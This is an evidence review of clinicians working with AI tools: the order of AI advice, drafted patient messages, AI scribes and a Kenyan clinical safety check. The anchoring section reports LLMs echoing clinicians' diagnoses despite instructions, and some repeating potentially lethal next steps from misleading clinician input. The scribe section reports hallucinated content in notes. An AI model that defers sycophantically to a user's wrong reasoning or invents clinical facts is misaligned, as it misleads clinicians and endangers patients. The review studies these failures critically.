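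*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found a smaller effect among experts. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's findings together with the image, and eight had to answer before seeing them. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists reported it 71% of the time if they saw the AI's findings immediately and 65% if they answered first. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so answering first did not take noticeably longer.

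However, those who answered first revised only 5% of the findings on which they and the AI disagreed, even though the AI was more accurate overall. This suggests that committing to an answer first can replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues also answered first but were much more willing to change their answers. Accuracy improved for 37 of the 46 and fell for one. But they gave up about a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong, so answering first did not prevent over-reliance. CORA may have been more persuasive because it gave a written answer with citations, while the veterinary tool showed only a flag and a percentage.

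Cognitive forcing also has a mixed record without AI. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one study in which a mnemonic checklist improved medical students' diagnoses and another in which training students to use forcing strategies did not reduce their errors. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that steps built into the decision process work better than teaching people about bias beforehand. Software that hides the AI's answer until the clinician has entered their own would be such a step.

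### The argument for showing the AI first

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI first scored 3.0 points higher overall than those who saw it second, but the difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which the paper calls clinically actionable decisions. These decisions matter most to the patient but carry only 4 of the 19 marks for each case, so the gap is about a third of a mark. This was also one of several secondary comparisons, any of which could look significant by chance.

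Physicians averaged 631 seconds per case with AI first and 688 seconds with AI second, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded six physicians in the AI-second group who had not fully followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant.

Research from before LLMs also favours early suggestions. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2015) had 297 GPs diagnose nine simulated patients. Some saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking for more information, which raised accuracy by 6 percentage points. Others gave a diagnosis first and then saw which alternatives they could not yet rule out, which did not significantly improve accuracy. An early list can influence which questions the GP asks, whereas a late one has to change the GP's mind about a diagnosis they already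 favour.

These results do not show that early suggestions are safer. If seeing the AI first makes clinicians follow it more, they will score higher whenever the AI is mostly right, even if they check it less. Fogliato and colleagues provide the figures to illustrate this, for the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least:

| | AI shown immediately | Radiologist answers first |
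|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Showing the AI immediately gained 2 points when it was right and lost 4 when it was wrong. If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the average advantage of showing it immediately is

$$2(1-e)-4e=2-6e\ \text{percentage points}$$

which is positive until the AI is wrong a third of the time. The true threshold could be very different, because the gaps in the table are small enough to be due to chance. But the calculation shows why the better order may depend on the tool's error rate, and why a higher average score is compatible with more over-reliance. The stakes may matter too. Seeing the AI immediately had little effect on findings that needed urgent care, possibly because radiologists examined those more carefully anyway.

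The order may also affect how much clinicians vary. The veterinary radiologists agreed with each other more when they saw the AI immediately (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.55) than when they answered first (0.49). In the trial by Everett and colleagues, very low scores became rarer with either order, so a patient would be less likely to get an exceptionally poor assessment, arguably the kind of variation that matters most. Physicians with similar scores could still make different decisions, and the system sometimes suggested different diagnoses to different physicians for the same vignette.

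### When the AI copies the clinician

A second opinion from the AI sometimes made physicians' decisions worse. Scores on actionable decisions rose in 52 of the 146 AI-second cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). The gains were also larger, totaling 102 marks compared with 13 lost, and all but one of the losses were of a single mark. Losing one mark could still matter to a real patient if it stood for a missed test, and the scoring did not measure harm.

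The AI was also less independent than the design required. It was instructed to analyse the vignette before considering the physician's answers, but telling an LLM to disregard part of its input does not remove that part's influence. Everett and colleagues tested this on 29 randomly chosen cases from each group, using the same two vignettes. When the AI had received a physician's answers, its supposedly independent list included all three of that physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen any physician's answers. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

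A physician may list their diagnoses first to avoid anchoring on the AI, but an AI that sees that list can anchor on it. Its agreement is then poor evidence that the diagnosis is right. A physician who has missed the correct diagnosis may see their own three ideas repeated and stop looking.

Newer models also do this, to very different degrees. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases. Each model analysed a case alone, then with an expert's reasoning, and separately with the reasoning of an imaginary clinician who had missed the right diagnosis. Expert input raised the share of diagnosis lists containing the right answer by an average of 20.4 percentage points, partly because the expert had already named it. Misleading input lowered the share by an average of 5.4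 points, but by 29.8 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 dropped 10.4 points without its reasoning mode, which works through a problem before answering, and 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings, while Gemini 3 Pro dropped almost none.

The misleading input included next steps that expert raters thought could kill the patient, and some models repeated these as well. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of these steps at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11%.

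A model that resists clinicians' wrong diagnoses may also resist their correct ones. When the simulated clinician argued for a different diagnosis, GPT-4o almost always accepted it, whether the clinician was right (100%) or wrong (97%). GPT-5 with reasoning accepted only 6% to 7% of the wrong diagnoses, but also only 26% to 28% of the correct ones. Lopez and colleagues suggest using such a model for a separate second opinion instead of trying to reach agreement with it through discussion.

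With an added statement that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash regained most or all of the accuracy they had lost to misleading input, and they still benefited from expert input. However, the statement did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

Lopez and colleagues also recommend getting the AI's list before typing in one's own reasoning, at least with models that tend to agree with the user. A physician could do this without reading the list first, by recording a diagnosis in the patient's notes, sending the AI only the facts of the case, and sharing the diagnosis once the AI has produced its list. The physician and the AI would then each form an initial opinion without seeing the other's. Everett and colleagues did not test this arrangement. A few physicians in their AI-second group pasted in only the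 vignette by mistake, but there were too few to show whether it helped.

### Vignettes and live consultations

A vignette gives the physician a finished summary, after someone else has questioned and examined the patient and decided which details are relevant. Vignettes therefore cannot show whether AI leads physicians to ask better questions or to overlook a sign that nobody has written down. They also cannot show what happens to patients, or whether a busy clinician would still record an independent answer after months of using a tool that is usually right. The volunteers in the Everett trial, by contrast, were given paid time for the task and reminded that the AI could be wrong.

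*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, published in September 2026, removed one of these limits by having physicians gather the information themselves. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by GPT-4o, based on deliberately difficult cases. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, an assistant from Medsys AI listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. The AI's opinion therefore developed alongside the physician's, rather than coming before or after it.

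Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. The right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, an adjusted difference of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). Physicians also ranked the right diagnosis first more often with the assistant, but this difference could be due to chance. Consultations with the assistant took about 35 seconds (10.7%) longer. Neither group could look anything up, so the benefit over normal practice may be smaller. One of the three authors works for Medsys AI.

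To measure over-reliance, the researchers also ran the assistant in the background of consultations where physicians could not see it. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Physicians who could not see it independently did the same in 19 of 47 (40%), so counting every shared error as over-reliance would greatly exaggerate the problem. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so the assistant may have misled physicians often or hardly at all.

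The assistant seemed to help most on the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy was 44 points higher with it. On the easiest quarter, accuracy was 8 points lower with it. Both figures may be exaggerated because the researchers judged difficulty by how the unassisted physicians did on the same cases. If those physicians happened to do well on a case, it would count as easy and the assistant would look harmful.

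A live assistant may also be no more independent than a chatbot that has been given the physician's diagnosis, because its only input is a conversation in which the physician chooses the questions. If the physician never asks about recent travel, the assistant also lacks that information, unless it prompts the physician to ask.

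## AI-drafted patient messages and visit notes: time saved and errors missed

Asking clinicians to answer before they see the AI's output may help in diagnosis, but a clinician who has already written a reply to a patient has no use for a draft. The AI therefore almost always drafts messages and notes first, and the clinician checks them. A draft saves time only if reading and correcting it is quicker than writing from scratch. Clinicians who hurry the checking save more time but also let errors through, so a large time saving is not necessarily good.

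Suppose a clinician takes *w* seconds to write a reply, *r* to read a draft and *c* to correct it. The clinician uses a share *u* of the drafts and writes the other replies from scratch. Reading takes time on every message, but a draft saves writing only when the clinician uses it, so the average saving per message is

$$u(w-c)-r$$

In a 2023 pilot at Stanford, clinicians took about 147 seconds to write a reply and used about a fifth of the AI drafts. If correcting a draft took 47 seconds (an invented figure), each draft they used would save 100 seconds of writing, or 20 seconds averaged over all messages. Spending 20 seconds reading each draft would cancel that saving. Better drafts would save more time because clinicians would use more of them and correct them less. Careless reading would also save time, and timing data can't distinguish it from better drafts.

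### Faulty drafts that physicians sent

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment in which Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians check AI drafts. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending" it. Four drafts contained planted errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists these as a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

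For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct the error adequately. Only one physician corrected all four drafts. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four others must have edited it without adequately correcting the error. A hospital that counts edited messages as checked would miss these errors. Afterwards, 75% judged the drafts safe to use and 90% said they trusted them.

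All the physicians saw drafts, so the experiment cannot show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis writing on their own. The misspelled drug name is easier to attribute to the draft. Biro and colleagues suspect automation complacency, because the other 14 drafts were sound. Faulty drafts are presumably even rarer in a real inbox.

A rough calculation shows what such checking could mean for patients. In a study of GPT-4 drafts by researchers at Mass General Brigham, 7% were unsafe to send unedited. If reviewers miss 70% of the unsafe drafts, the share of messages that go out unsafe is

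$$0.07\times 0.70=0.049$$

or about 5 in 100. Neither figure describes current tools. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models probably make fewer dangerous errors, though the remaining ones may be harder to spot. The 70% is based on 20 physicians and four planted errors, not on the errors a model typically makes. The calculation also assumes that clinicians use every draft. If they used only a fifth, as at Stanford, about 1 message in 100 would go out unsafe because of the draft, supposing that the drafts they picked were no safer than the rest.

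### Replies that take as long as before

In the five-week Stanford pilot, the time the 162 clinicians spent on each reply did not change significantly. But the 73 who completed surveys before and after the pilot reported less exhaustion and a lower workload, down from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale. The pilot had no comparison group, and clinicians who liked the tool may have been more likely to answer both surveys. Correcting a draft may also be less tiring than writing a reply from scratch, even if it takes as long.

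Later use at a New York health system looked similar. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the activity logs of 75 staff from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts. Changes to the prompt raised use from 12% to 20%, so better drafts helped, but most still went unused. Staff dealt with messages 6.76% faster, although they needed slightly more steps to do it. This doesn't show that they spent less time working, since a patient can get an earlier answer from a clinician who works just as long. The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that got no response, and reading any of those drafts took time without saving any.

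*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, also found that clinicians in real deployments seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

### Questions missing from the drafts

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a Dartmouth study, looks more closely at why drafts need so much editing. The researchers collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and primary care clinicians at a rural health system. They used 144,000 of these to train models and tested the drafts on three sets of 100 to 300 messages. Software compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message, and counted what the clinician would have to add and delete. The researchers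 did not time anyone.

The best drafts, from Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra instructions, contained 43% of what the clinician had written. But only 20% of the drafts' content matched the clinician's reply, so the clinician would have to delete most of it. Combining the two figures, Seegmiller and colleagues estimate that the best models would reduce editing by 25% to 26%. Using another clinician's reply as the draft would reduce it by 24%.

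This comparison suggests that the method overstates how much clinicians would edit the drafts. Two competent clinicians answer the same message differently, and the software counts every difference as an edit, even when either reply would have been fine. A clinician might happily send a draft that they would never have written. That saves time, but the draft can then influence what patients are told, and the drafts differed from clinicians' replies in a consistent direction. The table shows how often replies contained four kinds of content. The drafts are from three small models, before and after the researchers adapted them.

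| Content of the reply | Clinicians | Unadapted drafts | Adapted drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Question about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% | 31% |

Clinicians often asked for more information, whereas the unadapted models gave an assessment and a plan. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The draft suggested the medication might require changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A clinician who checked the draft only for false statements might not have noticed the missing question, which would be an error of omission.

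The 33% improvement in accuracy that Dartmouth reports came from training the models on eight themes, such as empathy, questions and logistics, that the researchers had worked out with 13 clinicians. The themes were the same for every physician, so the paper does not support Dartmouth's statement that the gain came from adapting the AI to how individual physicians communicate. The 33% is also a relative gain. On the two main test sets, the small models' average score rose from 0.10 to 0.14 and from 0.16 to 0.20, where 1 would mean that the draft needed no editing.

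Seegmiller and colleagues recommend adapting drafts to each clinician because clinicians differ so much, but they have not tested this. Adapting drafts would probably reduce editing. However, drafts that imitated a physician who rarely asks questions would rarely include any, and the physician would see nothing to correct.

Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, says colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He thinks editing 75% of a draft may take longer than writing the message, and guesses that the benefit becomes substantial when clinicians edit less than 30%. By the paper's estimate, even the best models leave clinicians with about 75% of the work. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, and the team still plans to measure how long editing takes.

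### Trials of AI scribes

The evidence for AI scribes is better than the evidence for drafted messages, and includes two randomised trials published in *NEJM AI* in late 2025. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) randomly assigned 238 physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. Over two months, physicians with Nabla cut their time per note by 41 seconds, to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. But the control group also got 18 seconds faster, so the scribe accounts for only about 23 seconds of the reduction. DAX had no significant effect.

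Physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, which diluted the result. If Nabla made no difference to the other visits, it saved roughly 78 seconds on each note it drafted.

At the University of Wisconsin, 66 practitioners received Abridge's AI scribe in three waves. The researchers chose at random who went first, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, report that the scribe saved 0.34 hours (about 20 minutes) on notes per eight-hour day, after excluding a few extreme values. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* gives the published figure as 0.36 hours.

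The larger studies since then have not been randomised. One followed 902 physicians at Beth Israel Lahey Health in Massachusetts through 1.6 million visits up to January 2026, as reported in Infosalus' *La IA ahorra tiempo a los médicos al redactar informes*. Another, reported in TUN's *AI Scribes Ease Doctors’ Paperwork, Modestly Cut EHR Time*, covered several US health systems. In Tan's (2026) *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, observers in Singapore timed nine clinicians over 169 consultations with and without a scribe.

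| Setting | Design | Time saved on notes |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA, Nabla | Randomised | 23 seconds a note |
| UCLA, DAX Copilot | Randomised | No clear saving |
| Wisconsin | Randomised | 20 minutes a day |
| Beth Israel Lahey Health | Before and after enrolment | 1.2 minutes a visit |
| Several US health systems | Observational | 16 minutes a day |
| Singapore | Timed by observers | 48 seconds a consultation |

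These results are similar when converted to time saved per day. A clinician with 20 visits a day would save 16 minutes at the Singapore rate and 24 at the Beth Israel rate, close to the savings in Wisconsin and the multi-site study. Clinicians who use a scribe regularly can therefore expect to save perhaps 15 minutes a day, or somewhat more. Frequent users at Beth Israel saved 2.5 minutes a visit, but they had chosen to use the tool often, probably because it suited their work.

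Much larger savings come from small or artificial tests. In a Canadian simulation, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, documentation time fell by 69%, but the whole encounter was not significantly shorter. Nation.Cymru's *AI cuts time spent writing clinic letters by 70%* reports that staff in a small Cardiff trial also spent 54% less time on discharge letters. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rates the certainty of the time savings as low, and its pooled estimate is compatible with no saving.

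The effect on burnout is promising but uncertain. In Wisconsin, the share of practitioners with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. UCLA physicians with either scribe had burnout scores about 7% better than the control group's. Everyone in these trials knew whether they had a scribe, and people who expect a tool to help may report feeling better. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, which had no control group, found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days in six health systems, while *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found no significant change.

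The more serious gap is that most of these studies measure how long a clinician has the note open, so a physician who signs every note unread would appear to benefit most from the scribe. The Beth Israel study did not examine the quality of the notes. In *AI Scribes*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) regard safety as the urgent unanswered question about these tools, which clinicians adopted well before robust evidence was available.

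### Errors in the notes

The most detailed count of errors comes from a pilot at the University of California, Davis. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report that 31 physicians created 7,545 notes with an AI scribe in July and August 2024 and assessed 356 of the drafts for errors. The physicians found that 18% of these drafts left out something they would have included. Hallucinations, meaning false information that nobody had mentioned in the visit, appeared in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the draft misused something that had been said, such as by recording a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

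Most of the errors were mild to moderate, but 19 drafts (5.3%) contained one that the physician thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft told the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another said a patient had diabetes when they did not. The physicians judged drafts of their own visits and could count only the errors they noticed, so the true rates may be higher, but some of the omissions may have been matters of taste.

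UCLA physicians said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most often omissions and wrong pronouns, and the trial recorded one mild safety event. The Wisconsin team used an LLM to score sampled notes, which averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness, but one LLM may miss the same mistakes as another.

*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of AI and clinician-written notes on the same appointments. The AI notes scored higher overall (37.1 out of 40, against 34.6), mainly because they were more thorough and better organised, but slightly lower for accuracy. With so few notes, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Reviewers may still miss errors in the AI notes, because a tidy note gives little reason to suspect them.

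AI scribes can also write different notes about the same conversation. In *Are LLMs reliable?*, Carandang, Araña and colleagues (2025) had 12 models, now outdated, write ten notes from each of 112 transcripts, with settings that minimised randomness. GPT-4o typically wrote a different note each time, although its notes scored about 97.5% for similarity of meaning. As with the scores Shyr and colleagues used, notes could score highly even if one omitted a symptom or changed a dose.

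Afshar and Baumann warn that unannounced updates are a problem with scribes too. During preparations for the Wisconsin trial, a change to the note template cut the accuracy of diagnosis codes from 79% to 35%, according to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025). Accuracy recovered after the team redesigned the template and trained the users, but it is unclear how much the training contributed.

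### Whether clinicians stop editing

Physicians at Davis typically changed 9% of the words in a note and left 14.9% of notes unedited. If serious errors were equally common in edited and unedited notes, about 8 notes in 1,000 would have entered the record unedited with a serious error (0.053 × 0.149 ≈ 0.008). The real figure could be close to zero, because 68% of the assessed drafts had no reported errors and physicians may have left only good drafts unedited. The estimate excludes notes that a physician edited without fixing the serious error, as happened with messages in the experiment by Biro and colleagues.

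The average share of words each physician changed in the scribe's drafts ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Some of this variation reflects specialty, since ear, nose and throat doctors changed about a third of the words and family doctors 8%. But two family doctors using the same scribe could presumably still produce records of very different reliability.

No published study appears to have followed the same clinicians long enough to show whether they edit less as they get used to a scribe. The Davis pilot lasted only two months and reported averages for the whole period. Taylor and colleagues recommend monitoring the share of unedited notes as an early sign of falling vigilance, but a rise in that share could also mean that the scribe had improved or that clinicians had stopped making minor wording changes. To tell these apart, a hospital could regularly compare a sample of signed notes with the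 recordings and count the remaining errors. Less editing would be of little concern if those errors did not increase.

### Checking against the clock

Clinicians usually check drafts between patients or at the end of the day, so it matters whether time pressure makes over-reliance worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was an image detector, not an LLM, and its mistakes were real rather than planted by the researchers.

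The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer that agreed with the AI's. The rate was the same with and without the countdown (19 of 280 each). But these wrong estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19 without it.

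Experts also moved further towards the AI's estimate when they were short of time. Rosbach and colleagues measured this as

$$\text{reliance}=\frac{|\text{final}-\text{first}|}{|\text{final}-\text{AI}|+|\text{final}-\text{first}|}$$

An expert who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a reliance of 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a modest but statistically significant increase. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

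The AI still brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average. Around the 25% threshold, though, experts gave up a correct answer in 38 cases and adopted a correct one from the AI in 29. The AI may not have caused all of these changes, because people do not always give the same estimate two weeks apart, and the study had no group that repeated the task without help.

How far this applies to messages and notes is uncertain. Some earlier studies found more reliance on automation under time pressure, and others found less. Rosbach and colleagues point out that a countdown on a single image is unlike a long list of patients. Text may be more vulnerable to time pressure than images are, because it takes longer to check. Researchers could test this directly by giving clinicians the same faulty drafts with either ample or limited time and counting the errors they send.

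### Who gets the saved minutes

Some of the time saved seems to go to patients. In Singapore, clinicians made eye contact for 77% of the consultation with the scribe and 70% without it, and 27 of 39 surveyed patients agreed that their doctor had focused on them more. The total time per patient did not change significantly. Tan concludes that the scribe shifts clinicians' effort towards patients instead of letting them see patients faster.

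Clinicians hope above all for less after-hours work, but the results conflict. *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) reports that after-hours charting fell by up to 16.6% at the Philadelphia health system. The much larger Beth Israel study found no reduction. The Wisconsin trial initially found one, but it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded the most extreme 3% of observations. Clinicians' own estimates may be unreliable. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most clinicians reported saving hours a week outside clinic, but the records showed 13.6 fewer minutes a day spent on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week.

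Clinicians have added few visits. Those in the multi-site study completed about half an extra visit a week, and those at Beth Israel were no more productive. If a visit takes half an hour, half a visit takes 15 of the 80 minutes that the multi-site clinicians saved on notes each week. Employers can also benefit without adding visits. The University of Wisconsin's health system cut the number of clinicians with a remote human scribe from 250 to 35 and reduced its costs by $4.4 million. The clinicians who lost their scribes may have saved little time, because the AI replaced someone else's typing, and they may now have drafts that need more checking.

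Longer notes can offset some of the time saved. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, describes a study that found both changes. At 250 words a minute, an extra 100 words take each reader 24 seconds, about as long as Nabla saved per note at UCLA.

A hospital could instead reserve part of the saved time for checking, which clinicians are already expected to do under some laws on AI-written messages and records. At the Beth Israel average, a clinician with 20 visits a day saves 24 minutes. Slowly rereading five of the day's notes, at two minutes each, would take ten of those minutes and reveal some of the errors missed on the first reading.

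## An AI safety check in Kenyan primary care clinics

At Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, an LLM tool called AI Consult checks clinicians' work. This reverses the arrangement for AI-drafted messages and notes, which clinicians check. Patients at Penda usually see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma in clinical medicine and often has no senior doctor to consult. AI Consult reads what the officer types into the medical record and warns of possible mistakes. Researchers have studied it in tens of thousands of real visits, and the main problem they found was clinicians not acting on good advice.

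### From a button to automatic checks

When Penda introduced AI Consult in February 2024, officers had to click a button to get advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that officers asked for advice in 4% of visits at first and 47% eight months later. In interviews, some said they used it only for complex or unclear cases. This is a weakness of any tool that gives advice only on request, because a clinician who is confidently wrong sees no reason to ask.

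Even officers who asked the tool for advice often changed nothing. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which the officer had clicked the button. In 62% of these visits, the advice led to no change in the record. In 362 visits, officers kept a potentially harmful plan even though the tool had given helpful guidance.

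The tool gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and officers adopted at least part of it in 67 (58%). The researchers calculated that officers acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. This comparison probably exaggerates how readily officers followed bad advice. When the researchers re-examined the outputs with major safety concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already entered. An officer who ignored such an output would still appear to have adopted it.

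In January 2025, Penda launched a second version that runs automatically. Whenever an officer finishes typing in a main field, such as clinical notes, diagnosis or medications, the software sends the record to GPT-4o without the patient's name. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means moderate concerns, which the officer can choose to read. A red pop-up means a safety-critical problem, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The colours resemble the traffic light that Qazi and colleagues tested in vignettes, but Penda's colours rate the clinician's decision rather than the AI's answer.

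Officers thus commit to a decision before they see the AI's feedback, and they can leave a red alert unresolved. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes an officer who thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate and recommended checking his heart. She heard a whooshing sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

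Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the alerts right. It first ran the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also showed too many red alerts for missing details of the patient's history, so Penda made the threshold more lenient to stop officers from ignoring alerts altogether.

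### Coaching officers to act on alerts

Penda randomly gave half its clinicians the new version of AI Consult from 30 January to 18 April 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared the clinicians who had the tool with those who didn't, covering 39,849 visits by 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, looked for errors in the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. In the main period, from March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

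In February, clinicians had been trained to use the tool but got little follow-up. The last check was still red in 35% to 40% of visits, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. (For the comparison group, the software recorded the alerts without showing them.) Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts, found them mostly sound and began what they called active deployment:

- Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits and gave weekly coaching.
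- Teaching sessions used real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert and improved the patient's care.
- Managers told each clinician how often their visits ended in red and how they ranked against their peers, which surprised many of them.
- Coaches asked clinicians to type during the visit, because some had been writing their notes after the patient had already collected the medicine.

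The share of visits ending in red then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in errors also grew:

| Reduction in errors with AI Consult (95% confidence interval) | February | March and April |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment errors | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

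Coaching probably helped, but the study cannot show how much. Penda also made the software faster during February and fixed alerts that had not appeared reliably, and clinicians gained practice. In addition, the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap.

For coaching, Penda ranked clinicians by how often they cleared red alerts. This measure rewards clinicians for following wrong alerts as well as right ones, and they can clear some alerts by rewording the note without changing the patient's care. Counting only alerts that a physician had reviewed and judged correct would avoid rewarding over-reliance, but it would take reviewers' time.

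Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits with an initial red alert also fell, from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the comparison group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes, which would be the opposite of deskilling. They may also have been learning what to put in a note to avoid a red alert. Testing the same clinicians with the tool switched off would help to distinguish between these explanations.

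The size of the error reduction is uncertain for other reasons. The published figures imply that the reviewing physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that such high error rates and an unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the benefit. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. The reviewers judged care from written records, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some apparent errors in the comparison group may have been good care that clinicians didn't record.

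OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, chose the physician raters and took part in the analysis. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the company also advised on developing the tool.

Visits took longer with AI Consult, typically 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 minutes without it. At Penda's volume of roughly 1,000 visits a day, that would add 57 hours of clinicians' time each day. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

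### The randomised trial

A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI Consult helps patients. Researchers from outside Penda ran it with three Penda co-authors from the earlier study. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with the tool (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and two of the Penda authors hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

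The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers who did not know which officers had the tool phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Kenyan family physicians, who also did not know which officers had it, then judged each reported problem.

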